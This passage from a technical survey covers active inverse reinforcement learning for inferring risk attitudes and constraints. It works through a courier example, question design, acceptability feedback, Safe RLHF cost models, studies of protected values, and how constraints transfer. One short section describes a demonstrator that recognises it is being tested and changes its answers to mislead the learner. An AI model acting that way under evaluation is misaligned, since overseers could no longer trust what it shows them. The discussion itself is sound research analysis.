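The learner therefore first offers the courier a gain of 10 at a risk of 0.02. If the courier accepts, it must be the penalized-reward or the risk-averse one, and offering a gain of 25 at a risk of 0.10 distinguishes the two. If it refuses, offering a gain of 5 at a risk of 0.005 distinguishes the chance-constrained courier from the strictly constrained one. Two questions are always enough, whereas a learner that had to choose its questions in advance would need all three. Starting with one of the 0.81-bit questions would take 2.25 questions on average.

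Offering more routes at once can save another question, because a single choice can then distinguish all four types of courier. Suppose the courier can take the long route or one of three short cuts, which gain 5 at a risk of 0.005, 15 at 0.02 and 35 at 0.10. The strictly constrained courier takes the long route, and the chance-constrained courier takes the short cut that gains 5. For the penalized-reward courier the short cuts are worth 3, 7 and −5, so it takes the one that gains 15. For the risk-averse courier they are worth 3, 7 and 15, so it takes the one that gains 35.

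### When a distinguishing question exists

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) turn this loop into an algorithm and prove when it works. One intended use is robo-advising, where a program recommends investments and must learn a client's attitude to risk from a questionnaire.

In this setup, the demonstrator assigns a cost to each possible outcome and ranks its actions by a weighted average of CVaRs at different fractions β. The learner doesn't know the costs or the weights, but it has a finite list of candidate combinations that includes the right one. To ask a question, the learner sets the probability of every outcome under each action. The demonstrator then picks the action it considers least risky.

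A distinguishing environment for two candidates is one in which no action is optimal for both. Theorem 3.2 guarantees that one exists for any two different candidates, under three conditions:

- There are at least three outcomes and two actions.
- Each candidate gives every outcome a different cost, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst.
- Each candidate inflates the probability of bad outcomes by at most some finite factor. For CVaR the factor is 1/β, so this excludes an agent that considers only the worst case.

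With only two possible outcomes, every candidate would choose the action with the lower chance of the worse outcome, and no question could separate the candidates. The courier's problem has three outcomes: 0 for the long route, the gain g, and g minus the loss.

For example, suppose two candidates assign the same losses of 0, 0.5 and 1 to the outcomes, but one averages losses over the worst 5% of cases (β = 0.05) and the other over the worst 20% (β = 0.2). The demonstrator can choose a mild gamble, with a 10% chance of losing 0.5, or a severe one, with a 4% chance of losing 1. Over the worst 5%, the mild gamble loses 0.5 on average and the severe one 0.8, so the first candidate predicts the mild gamble. Over the worst 20%, the averages are 0.25 and 0.20, so the second predicts the severe one.

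Theorem 3.3 extends the result to a demonstrator that acts indefinitely and discounts future costs at a rate the learner doesn't know. The learner now designs the transition probabilities and sees the demonstrator's whole policy. If two candidates differ in their costs, risk measure or discount factor, there are transition probabilities under which they share no optimal policy for at least one starting state.

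Cheng and colleagues also generalize the four-route question. They prove that if L candidates have the same costs and differ only in their risk measures, one question with L options and 2L + 1 possible losses can separate them all. But their algorithm uses two options, partly because a demonstrator given too many may choose badly.

### Weights built from regret

The learner could strike out each candidate that predicts the wrong action. Cheng and colleagues instead reduce its weight according to its regret, which is how much riskier the chosen action was, by that candidate's measure, than the best one available:

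regret(a, ℓ) = ρ_ℓ(a) − min over b of ρ_ℓ(b)

weight(ℓ) ∝ exp(−k · total regret of ℓ so far)

Here ρ_ℓ(a) is the risk of action a under candidate ℓ, and the learning rate k sets how fast the weights change. Weights of this exponential form are called a Gibbs measure.

If the demonstrator picks the mild gamble, the candidate with β = 0.2 has a regret of 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05. With k = 4, this multiplies the candidate's weight by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, so reaching odds of 20 to 1 against it takes 15 such answers, while striking it out would take only one. Cheng and colleagues believe reweighting, though slower, could cope better with a demonstrator's occasional mistakes, but they don't test this.

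Even if the learner draws environments uniformly at random, the weight of the true candidate converges to 1 with probability 1 (Propositions 4.2 and 4.4). The true candidate always has zero regret. Each false candidate has a distinguishing environment, and slightly different environments also distinguish it because regret changes continuously with the probabilities. Random draws keep producing such environments, so the false candidate's regret grows without limit.

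To choose questions deliberately, the learner needs a score for how well an environment separates candidates i and j. Cheng and colleagues multiply i's regret at j's favorite action by j's regret at i's favorite action. (They minimize the negative of this product.) The product is large only if each candidate's favorite is a bad choice by the other's measure. For the two gambles, it is 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015. If the learner raises the mild gamble's chance of a loss to 20% and the severe one's to 5%, the product becomes 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and three answers then separate the candidates as well as 15 did before.

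With more than two candidates, the learner can maximize this score for the two with the highest current weights, or maximize the average score over pairs of candidates drawn according to their weights.

### Random against designed questions

Cheng and colleagues compared these methods in simulations with three outcomes, two actions and 36 candidates. The learner chose from 500 environments, and the team repeated each experiment 25 times. With random questions, the weight of the true candidate took up to 5,000 rounds to converge. Both design methods were much faster, and the one that used the top two candidates was slightly faster than the other.

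In the version with many steps and an unknown discount factor, learning took longer and the two design methods were about equally fast. The averaging method varied less between runs, probably because the true candidate may not be among the top two early on. Cheng and colleagues point out that nobody will answer hundreds of questions. A higher learning rate produces a confident answer sooner but makes that answer more likely to be wrong.

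All the candidates in these experiments are combinations of costs and risk measures. None is a limit or a ban, so to cover all four couriers the learner must also assign a regret to each constrained candidate for when the courier takes a forbidden route. If that regret is infinite, one mistake by the courier permanently eliminates the true explanation. A fixed, finite regret avoids this. With k = 4, a regret of 0.75 cuts the candidate's weight to a twentieth of its previous value after each forbidden trip, regardless of the gain.

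The list also has to stay finite, because no single trip separates a ban from every possible penalty.

### Halving the range and cutting the set

Once the learner knows which kind of courier it faces, it can choose questions that measure the setting. In the repeated inverse reinforcement learning of Amin and colleagues, the demonstrator has a private reward for each state, and the learner adds its own task reward. From each state the demonstrator can stay or move to a reference state worth zero. If it stays, the two rewards must sum to at least zero. The learner then adjusts the task reward, and each demonstration halves the range of possible private rewards in every state at once. The number of demonstrations needed to reach an accuracy of ε grows only with log(1/ε), however many states there are.

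When someone else chooses the tasks, the learner acts first and receives a demonstration only after a bad enough mistake. Amin and colleagues prove that in this setting the worst-case number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to the number of states.

The same halving can measure the courier's penalty, K. If earlier answers put K between 250 and 500, offering a trip with a gain of 7.5 and a risk of 0.02 tests whether K is above 375, and eight such questions narrow the range to a width of about 1. If the courier has a chance constraint instead of a penalty, it refuses every trip at a risk of 0.02, and the estimate of K climbs to the top of the range. A learner whose estimate ends at the edge of its range should therefore reconsider whether the courier has a penalty at all.

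In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) present a way to choose questions about risk. They build on Singh and colleagues' method, which uses observed actions to rule out probability distributions that the demonstrator might have in mind, though many actions rule out nothing new. In the driving version, the learner controls the car the participant is following and favors maneuvers likely to narrow the set of distributions in a direction it has not yet explored. In six simulated systems, choosing disturbances this way made learning faster and less variable than choosing them at random.

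### What makes an answer worth having

An answer that is hard to predict may still be uninformative. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested several ways of choosing where a demonstration should start in a grid world with a "jail" that no agent can leave. Under one rule, the learner picked the start from which the demonstrator's actions were hardest to predict. Every action in the jail has the same effect, so the demonstrator acts at random there, and the learner requested only demonstrations that started in the jail. Choosing starts by expected information gain avoids this problem. Similarly, if the learner offers the courier two equally good safe routes, it can't predict which one the courier will take, but it learns nothing about the zone from the choice.

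An answer can be informative without changing what the learner should do. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pick the environment in which the learner's best policy would lose the most reward, averaged over the reward functions it still considers possible. Suppose only the penalized-reward and risk-averse couriers remain. Asking about a gain of 25 at a risk of 0.10 would separate them and yield a full bit of information. But if the learner will only work where no risk exceeds 0.05, the expected loss is already zero and it can stop asking. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also base their stopping rule on how well the learned policy is expected to perform. The "risk" in their title is the learner's risk of performing badly, not the demonstrator's attitude to risk.

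Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how quickly such a search can succeed. Their learner first cycles through the available environments, then repeatedly picks the one with the most information left to gain. After the first phase, its worst loss across these environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

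In a test with 100 random mazes, a version without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as simple cycling did with 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were all out of reach. The demonstrator then wandered at random, which showed that the squares it could reach were all worth the same.

Choosing environments carefully can't make up for a poor set to choose from. Villin and colleagues show that if no environment in the set reveals a particular part of the reward, the error remains however many demonstrations the learner collects. Their theory also assumes that the demonstrator is risk-neutral and faces no constraints.

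*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) describes a method for learning constraints by choosing where each demonstration starts and ends. The method finds the least certain point on the likely boundary of the forbidden region, then places the start and goal so that the shortest allowed path should touch the boundary there. For a simulated quadcopter, it correctly classified 99.2% of test points as safe or unsafe, compared with 94.2% for random starts and goals. The method assumes that the boundary is a hard constraint. To test whether crossing it is only penalized, the learner could choose a start and goal that make the detour much longer and see whether the demonstrator cuts through.

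### When the right explanation isn't on the list

Cheng and colleagues also tested a list of 21 candidates that left out the true CVaR level. The candidates' levels were evenly spaced from 0.1 to 0.9, and the true level, 0.24, lay halfway between two of them. The learner eventually settled on a neighboring candidate when the questions were designed, but never settled on one when they were random. Cheng and colleagues count this in favor of designed questions, and a neighbor may be good enough when candidates are this close together. But the weights on the candidates always add up to one, so a learner can become just as confident in a candidate that is far from the truth.

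For example, the two-question procedure would identify a courier with K = 800 as chance-constrained. The learner can check this result by asking one more question whose answer the selected explanation clearly predicts. If this courier then accepts a gain of 25 at a risk of 0.02, none of the four explanations fits, so the learner's list is incomplete.

A list of explanations could easily omit reference points. Ratliff and Mazumdar model people who judge each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to what they expected, and who typically avoid risk over gains but seek it over losses. The order of the questions could then affect the answers, since a gain of 5 may feel like a loss after an offer of 25.

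### Slips and close calls

Suppose each of the courier's answers has a 5% chance of being a mistake. The first question then yields 0.71 bits of information instead of 1. After a refusal at a gain of 10 and an acceptance at a gain of 5, the learner is only 86% sure that the courier is chance-constrained. If it repeats both questions and gets the same answers, it can be 99% sure, provided the mistakes are independent. They may not be, because a courier that misreads the map may make the same mistake every time.

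Slips are more common when the options are close in value, so the learner can reduce them by making the better choice more obvious. At a temperature of 1, a question that offers a gain of 10 at a risk of 0.02 yields 0.73 bits. Raising the gain to 14 increases the short route's value from 2 to 6 for the penalized-reward and risk-averse couriers, and the question then yields 0.99 bits.

### A demonstrator who knows it is a test

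Chen and colleagues wanted to compare active and ordinary questioning on the same drivers, but participants tended to change their driving style between runs to "do better". The team instead analyzed single continuous sessions and checked afterwards whether the method would have favored the maneuvers that proved informative, so their evidence from human drivers is indirect.

A courier has even more reason to change its behavior if it knows that its answers will set the rules for future deliveries. It might refuse every risky trip to look responsible, and the learner would infer a ban. Adaptive questioning can make this worse, because a misleading first refusal stops the learner from asking the question that would separate a penalty from risk aversion. Mixing test trips with ordinary deliveries makes the tests harder to recognize. The learner can also repeat an early question and treat a changed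 answer as a warning that the answers may be misleading.

### Questions too dangerous to carry out

A courier that accepts a gain of 25 at a risk of 0.10 has a one in ten chance of entering the zone. The learner can ask a safer question, but the answer will be less reliable. A gain of 22 at a risk of 0.06 still separates the penalized-reward courier from the risk-averse one, but the short route is now worth −2 to one and 2 to the other, so at a temperature of 1 each would give the wrong answer about 12% of the time. The learner could also ask several questions and carry out only one, chosen at random, as Holt and Laury did with their payments.

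Qiu and colleagues reduce the danger by requiring each start and goal to have a minimum probability of being safe, and their method requires no violations. In their experiments, however, this minimum was only 0.55 for most starts and goals and 0.3 for the rest. The method relies on a demonstrator who already knows the boundary and keeps the path from start to goal safe.

A simulator removes the danger, but it may also remove some of the caution the learner wants to measure, as Holt and Laury found with hypothetical money. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, avoid running the trips. Their method generates new environments, computes the best routes there under different possible preferences, and has a person rank them. In tests on grid worlds and real street maps, this improved the learned rewards. The person can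 rank a dangerous route without anyone taking it, but the learner then has a stated preference instead of a choice with real consequences.

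## Asking people what is acceptable

A courier's refusals are evidence only about the trips that came up. As the tests of stakes showed, a learner that can offer gains up to 100 and risks down to 0.001 can't distinguish a ban from a penalty of 100,000. The courier can settle the matter by saying, "I would not drive into the zone for any amount." That covers a gain of a million as well as a gain of 5, though nobody could test the larger one. This is acceptability feedback, a person's direct judgment that an outcome, a risk or a trade is or is not allowed.

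Asking what is acceptable can also show why someone made a choice. When the courier takes the long route at g = 5 and p = 0.02, the short route may be forbidden or merely worse. If the learner asks whether the short route is acceptable on its own, a courier with a penalized reward can answer "allowed, but not worth it", while a strictly constrained one answers "not allowed".

### Three questions and a fourth

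A short set of questions separates most of the explanations:

1. Would any gain make a certain entry into the zone acceptable?
2. Would a one-in-a-million risk of entry be acceptable for a gain of 5?
3. You refused a gain of 5 at a risk of 0.02. Would you accept if the gain doubled?

| Courier | Certain entry for some gain | One-in-a-million risk | Twice the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalized-reward, K = 400 | yes, above 400 | yes | yes |
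| Risk-averse, worst 5%, loss 20 | yes, above 20 | yes | yes |
| Chance-constrained, limit 0.01 | no | yes | no |
| Strictly constrained | no | no | no |

The first question separates couriers that weigh an entry against the gain from those that don't, and the second separates a limit from a ban. The third checks the other two but could mislead on its own, because a courier with K = 800 needs a gain of 16 at that risk and would also say no. A courier that answers no, yes and yes fits none of the four explanations, but could have both a penalty of 400 and a limit of 0.05.

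The learner can separate the penalized-reward courier from the risk-averse one by asking what gain each would need at a risk of 0.1 and at a risk of 0.2. The penalized-reward courier needs 40 at a risk of 0.1 and 80 at 0.2, while the risk-averse courier needs 20 at both. A courier with a limit on its average risk may answer the first question with "yes, but on no more than one trip in a hundred", so the learner should allow answers other than a plain yes or no.

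Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, gave 50 people a finer set of answers for judging 15 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. People could mark several answers for each action. In 38% of cases they could not imagine any situation that would make the action acceptable. In 7% they could imagine one but thought it never happened in the real world. In 9% they thought such situations existed but that people could not recognize them, so it was best never to act. In 28% they called the action unacceptable as a general rule but allowed exceptions when one is sure enough.

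The first three answers would each lead to refusal every time. But someone who refuses because people misjudge the exceptions might want a more reliable judge to make exceptions, and a learner that recorded only "never" would miss this.

### Limits, rules and interventions

If the courier states a limit, the learner has an exact number instead of a range. "At most one in a hundred" puts the limit at 0.01, whereas the courier's refusal at p = 0.02 showed only that it was below 0.02. Stating a limit takes only a moment, but the courier needs to say whether it applies to each stretch of road or to each trip, because the same limit allows more risk over a whole trip if it applies to each stretch.

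A written rule, such as "no couriers in the zone", applies to trips that nobody has yet made, and the same rule can be given to every courier. It usually doesn't specify whether it covers routes that only might end in the zone, and it may have unwritten exceptions that everyone knows. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021), in *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, give the example of a driver who breaks the speed limit in an emergency. Their method learns a penalty for each constraint from what demonstrators do, so it would learn a penalty for speeding rather than a prohibition. The demonstrations can't show whether the driver thought the emergency made speeding acceptable or knowingly broke a rule that still applied.

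A supervisor can also step in when the courier does something wrong. Liu and colleagues point to a growing body of research on learning from such interventions, which is useful when people can't demonstrate the task by operating the system themselves. Calling the courier back from the short route at g = 5 and p = 0.02 is as ambiguous as the courier's own refusal, but the learner can infer from the timing of the call when the supervisor stopped finding the trip acceptable. Silence is weaker evidence because the supervisor may not have been looking, and watching constantly takes a lot of effort.

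### Labels on whole trips

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) have an evaluator watch a trajectory (one run of states and actions) and label segments of it only as safe or unsafe. A segment is unsafe if the agent entered any unsafe state during it. The researchers prefer yes-or-no labels because people are less consistent when they give numbers.

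The learner then has to work out which state made the segment unsafe. It gives every state in a segment the segment's label and estimates

P(state is safe) = appearances in safe segments / all appearances

The learner treats a state as unsafe if this estimate is below one half. Suppose couriers used a harmless side street on 30 trips that went on into the zone and on 20 that did not. The estimate is 0.4, so the learner wrongly counts the street as unsafe. If the labels are correct, it can't mistake an unsafe street for a safe one, because an unsafe street never appears in a safe segment. A policy that meets the limit under the learned costs therefore also meets it under the true costs, as long as the labels cover every state. Shorter segments reduce the mistakes but require more labels. *TraCeS* (2025) also tries to trace violations to single steps, using sparse labels on whole trajectories.

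Chirra and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots and highway driving. To reduce labeling, the method shows the evaluator only trajectories with enough unfamiliar states. In one comparison, it needed about 1,950 queries on average. In seven of eleven robot tasks, it came within about 80% of the best run of a method given the true costs. A script with access to those costs provided the labels, so the experiments don't show how human error would affect the method. The script labeled every state separately in the four hardest robot tasks and in the driving tasks, so the evidence for labeling whole trajectories comes from the simpler tasks.

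These labels don't show whether an unsafe state is forbidden or only penalized. Chirra and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the limit on total cost. They use the same kind of label in all eleven robot tasks, but set the limit to zero in seven and to 35 or 40 in the other four. In every task, a Lagrange multiplier enforces the limit by increasing the penalty for violations while the agent exceeds it. Even with a limit of zero, one simulated robot left its permitted area on 1.9% of its steps.

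### Comparisons have no zero

People can also compare two trips instead of judging each one. In the usual model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers trip i to trip j depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Rᵢ − Rⱼ)))

Adding 100 to the reward of every trip changes none of these probabilities. So a person who calls a risk of 0.02 safer than a risk of 0.10 may accept both, neither, or only the smaller one.

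Comparisons also leave out how much better one trip is than another. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) adds this information. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and says how the gaps between the groups compare. The model then replaces Rᵢ − Rⱼ in the formula with Rᵢ − Rⱼ − m, where R is now the average reward per step and the margin m is larger for groups that should be further apart. The probability is therefore high only when the reward difference is well above m. The method estimates which features of the environment are constraints and what penalty each constraint carries.

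In one test, a point moved toward a goal past two obstacles with penalties of 10 and 100. The learner had 60 demonstrations in each of three groups: good, bad and very bad. Without margins between the groups, it identified both obstacles but underestimated the penalty for the worse one. Its estimates improved when the researchers also specified that the gap between bad and very bad was about four times the gap between good and bad. They took that ratio from the true rewards, not from a person's judgment, and tried different margins until the learned rewards roughly reproduced it.

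In two further tests, a simulated half cheetah and a simulated ant received a penalty for going beyond a certain position, which the learner had to find. With 100 good and 100 bad demonstrations, the learner's root-mean-square error was about 0.3 for the half cheetah and 0.4 for the ant. The earlier method of Gaurav and colleagues had errors of about 8.4 and 10.2, but it was given 200 good demonstrations, some with violations, and no labels showing which were bad. The comparison is therefore better evidence that such labels help than that one algorithm is superior.

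Papadimitriou and Brown assume that constraints are soft and that each violation adds a fixed penalty, so their method always infers a finite penalty. The person can say that one violation is four times as bad as another, but no finite multiple expresses a ban.

### From a ban to a price in language models

Developers use the same kind of comparison to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single comparison can mix helpfulness with safety. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful than a refusal but less safe.

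Their raters therefore judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They first mark each response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then rank pairs of responses once for each quality. Raters agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness, compared with 61.7% when they used a single scale. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also handle images, raters ignore safety when they score helpfulness from 0 to 3, and a bare refusal scores 0.

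The safety marks supply the zero that comparisons lack. Dai and colleagues train a cost model C on both kinds of judgment. To use the marks, they imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, with a cost of 0, and treat an "unsafe" mark as a judgment that the response is more harmful than the imagined one:

P(marked unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

An unsafe response should therefore get a positive cost and a safe one a negative cost.

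The researchers can use this zero to state a ban, requiring the model to be as helpful as possible subject to C ≤ 0 for every response it could give. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this, so they limit the average of C instead. They then use a Lagrange multiplier λ, which they keep adjusting during training, to turn this limit into a penalty of λC on each response. The raters' verdict that a response is unacceptable thus becomes a penalty that enough helpfulness can outweigh.

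A limit of zero on average cost is equivalent to a ban only if costs are never negative. Here safe responses have negative costs, which can offset the costs of harmful ones. If nine responses cost −3 each and a tenth costs 20, the average is −0.7, so the model meets the limit although one response in ten is harmful. Dai and colleagues can make the limit stricter by adding a constant d to the average cost. With d = 1 this model would exceed the limit, but the limit would still apply only to the average.

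Human evaluators found the language model Alpaca-7B both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of training with this method. That is good evidence that separate feedback on helpfulness and harm improves a model, but it doesn't show that the model treats harm as forbidden.

Later work mostly keeps either the limit on the average or the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and aims to provide a guarantee that holds with high probability. That probability describes confidence in the result of training, not a tolerated rate of harmful responses. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, also start from a limit on every response, but find it too hard to enforce with neural networks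 and limit the average instead. Their method trains two models, where Safe RLHF needs three. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against safety while the model generates its response.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the safety limits, including those tried only to gather information. The method uses comparisons to estimate which changes would make a policy safer, and absolute safety judgments to estimate how far the policy is from the limits.

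A developer who wanted a ban could block every response with a positive estimated cost. The ban would be only as reliable as the cost model, which learned from raters who disagreed roughly a third of the time.

### Values that people call absolute

The main objection to all this feedback is that people may call something unacceptable whatever they are offered in return, and then accept it. Psychologists have studied such statements as expressions of protected values. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, define these as values that resist trade-offs with other values, especially economic ones, and suggest that they come from rules about actions rather than concern for consequences. In five studies, people who resisted trade-offs more also tended to treat the amount of harm as irrelevant and to see the rule as a moral obligation.

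Baron and Leshner tested how absolute these values are. In their sixth experiment, 49 people played a government official deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms ranged from rare stomach aches to the extinction of several species, and the benefits from cheaper farming to halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. For each pair of harm and benefit, participants rated 16 combinations of probabilities. They then said what would make the wheat acceptable. The researchers counted a value as protected if the participant said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm, or was unacceptable even without harm.

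The table shows how often participants approved the wheat when the benefit was certain.

| Risk of harm | No protected value | Protected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 72% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 | 34% | 7.5% |

A learner that took every protected value as a ban on any risk would have been wrong in 43% of cases at the smallest risk, but in only 7.5% of cases at a risk of 1 in 10.

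Approval depended on both the risk and the benefit. In the protected cases, at the smallest risk of one in ten million, it fell from 43% to 13% when the chance of the benefit dropped from 100% to 10%. Weighing harm against benefit would produce that drop. A limit on the probability of harm would not, although it could explain why approval fell as the risk rose. These figures are averages over many people and cases, so they may combine people who weigh harm against benefit with others who prohibit the harm outright. In 57% of the protected cases, participants did not approve the wheat even at the smallest risk with a certain benefit.

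The answer "only if there is no harm" is ambiguous because it doesn't mention risk. The seventh experiment used stricter wording. For each of ten harms, such as the loss of a species or the painful death of a dolphin, 52 people could say that an action should be allowed only if there was no chance of any harm. The researchers counted a value as protected if a participant chose this answer, or would allow the action given certainty of no harm but thought certainty impossible. Participants with protected values still accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance of the harm more than half the time. They accepted less as the number of instances rose from 1 to 125, and this effect did not differ significantly in size between protected and unprotected values.

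Participants' answers also depended on the order of the questions. They accepted actions against their protected values 36% of the time if they rated specific risks first, but only 18% if they stated their values first. A learner that asks the courier for the rule first may therefore get more consistent answers only because the courier remembers the rule it has just stated.

People also withdraw some absolute statements on reflection. In their fourth experiment, Baron and Leshner, who describe protected values as "strong opinions, weakly held," asked people to think of a benefit that would justify an action they had ruled out. In the groups challenged this way on half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items and stayed about the same on the others.

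### Rules that people hold and break

Baron and Leshner also answer part of the objection. People may sincerely want to protect endangered species and still buy products that harm them. When they notice the conflict, they may feel guilty and regret the purchase rather than revise the value. A norm can therefore be binding even for someone who sometimes breaks it.

This reply works well against evidence from behavior, but less well against the wheat experiment, because its participants considered a small risk and judged it acceptable rather than giving in to temptation. A better defense of their consistency is that protected values often concern actions. A courier may have an absolute rule against driving into the zone on purpose and see no conflict in taking a route with a tiny risk of ending up there. In that case, the learner should record a ban on the deliberate act and a separate limit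 or penalty for the risk.

The wording of the learner's question can also change the answer. Ritov and Baron (1999) found in *Protected values and omission bias* that people with protected values are more willing to sacrifice a forest to prevent a loss than to achieve a gain. The learner should therefore also ask a version of the "any gain" question about preventing a loss. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that people reacted with moral outrage to trades that put a price on sacred values, so if the question names a sum of money, a refusal may be a response to the question more than to the trade.

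Acceptability feedback is also useful after a violation. Suppose a courier that claims to obey a ban takes the short route once, at g = 50 and p = 0.02. If the trip was a deliberate choice, it refutes the ban and implies a penalty of 2,500 or less. The learner should accept that conclusion if the courier says a gain of 50 made the risk worth taking, but it can keep the ban and count the trip as a lapse if the courier says it should not have gone. The learner should ask before anyone knows how the trip ended, because a bad result could make the courier regret a risk it had considered acceptable.

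A courier might also take the short route whenever the gain exceeds 8 and regret it every time. A learner predicting the courier's next trip should then use a penalty of 400, but one driving the route on the courier's behalf has reason to follow the ban.

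## Using the result in a new setting when explanations remain tied

A learner often has to act before anyone has settled why the demonstrator was cautious. The courier may have left the company or given inconsistent answers. If the learner then works in a city with different gains and risks, explanations that implied the same routes in the old city can imply different ones.

### How a higher reward outbids a penalty

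Yue and colleagues compare two learners that are given the same reward and demonstrations from the same demonstrator. One learns a penalty, as in the simpler method of Hugessen and colleagues, while the other learns a cost and keeps it under a limit.

In their main example, the demonstrator takes a safe path worth 1 over a path worth 2 that passes through an unsafe state. Any penalty above 1 for entering that state explains the choice, and the learner settles on 1 + β, where β is positive. In a new environment, the unsafe path is worth 2 + β and the safe one 1 − β. The learner takes the unsafe path, because it is still worth 1 after the penalty, more than the safe path.

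A penalty above 1 + 2β would have kept the learner on the safe path in both environments and fitted the demonstration equally well. But the learner can't know in advance how far the rewards will rise.

Yue and colleagues also work through an example on a grid with two columns and five rows. The goal, at the top of the left column, is worth 10, the discount factor is 0.7, and a forbidden cell lies halfway up that column. With a penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell, going straight up from the cell below it is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.4, so the learner takes the detour. They then double the goal's value and add some randomness in four cells. The gain from going straight rises from 4.9 to 9.8, but the penalty stays at 3, so going straight is now worth 6.8 and the detour 4.0.

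Theorem 5.3 gives the general condition for this failure. A penalty makes the forbidden action worse than the allowed one by some margin. The penalty fails if moving to the new environment raises the value of the forbidden action, relative to every allowed action, by more than that margin. In the grid, the margin was about 0.5, and the move raised the value of going straight by about 3.3 more than the value of the detour.

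### What a learned constraint carries over

When the cost limit is zero, a learned ban holds however high the reward, because any positive cost rules an action out. By Lemma 5.2, the learned cost keeps the learner away from every forbidden action that would outperform the demonstrator's choice in both the old environment and the new one.

The lemma doesn't cover forbidden actions that offered no advantage in the original setting. Suppose the zone has a back entrance that saved no time in the old city. The courier's trips then contain no evidence that the back entrance is forbidden, and the learner may use it once a new depot makes it a shortcut.

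The guarantee is weaker when the limit on cost is above zero. Suppose, ignoring discounting, that entering a cell has a true cost of 1 and the limit is 0.8. A learned cost of 0.85 also explains why the demonstrator stays out. In a new environment, the same move enters the cell only 90% of the time. The learner calculates an expected cost of 0.765 and goes ahead, but the true expected cost is 0.9, which is over the limit.

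A learned cost still transfers better than a penalty when only the rewards change. In one gridworld with a limit of 0.015, the penalty kept the learner safe when the goal was worth 1.4 or less but failed at 1.6 and above. The learned cost worked at every value tested, up to 2. However, the theory for positive limits assumes that the demonstrator never randomizes, so it doesn't cover the courier that splits its trips between two routes to use the full amount an average limit allows.

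A learner could stay safe by forbidding everything the demonstrator didn't do, but it would earn very little reward. Theorem 5.7 gives conditions under which a learned ban also preserves good performance. It covers agents that choose somewhat randomly and visit every allowed state at least occasionally, and it assumes that the true constraint stays the same. Under these assumptions, using the learned cost in the new environment loses little reward if it would lose little with the new rewards and the old transitions, and if either the old and new transition laws are similar or the learned cost is accurate.

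The theorem is more useful for identifying these conditions than for calculating a loss. Its bound multiplies the loss under the old transitions by a constant that grows exponentially with the planning horizon. With net rewards no larger than 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the constant is more than 100 million.

Learning a constraint can also take more data than learning a penalty. The upper bound on the number of samples is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², apart from constants that depend on the task. This factor is 100 at γ = 0.9 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. The extra samples are used to estimate whether each action would have earned more than the demonstrator's choice, which determines whether the action needs a cost. Because the comparison is between upper bounds, it doesn't prove that a constraint always needs more data.

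### Did the demonstrator have a ban?

Yue and colleagues tested both learners in four gridworlds of 7 by 7 cells. In the old environments, the agent moved at random 5% of the time and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. In the new ones, it moved at random 10% of the time and the goal rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15 across the four gridworlds. The penalty learner reached good, safe behavior sooner in the old environments, but it entered forbidden cells in the new ones. In the new environments, the constraint learner's violations fell to about zero and its reward approached the demonstrator's.

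The same pattern appeared in a simulated half cheetah after the team raised its rewards by 10% and added noise to its observations. Each result comes from only three training runs, but the theory predicts the gridworld failures.

These experiments can't show that a demonstrator has a ban, because Yue and colleagues assumed one. They trained the demonstrators under the true constraints, and their theory treats any action that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's as a violation. Suppose instead that the demonstrator on the two paths really has a penalty of 1 + β. In the new environment, it would take the "unsafe" path and gain β. The penalty learner would then be right, and the learner with the ban would lose β on every run. Yue and colleagues measured the damage from mistaking a ban for a penalty, but not the damage from mistaking a penalty for a ban.

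### What each mistake costs the courier

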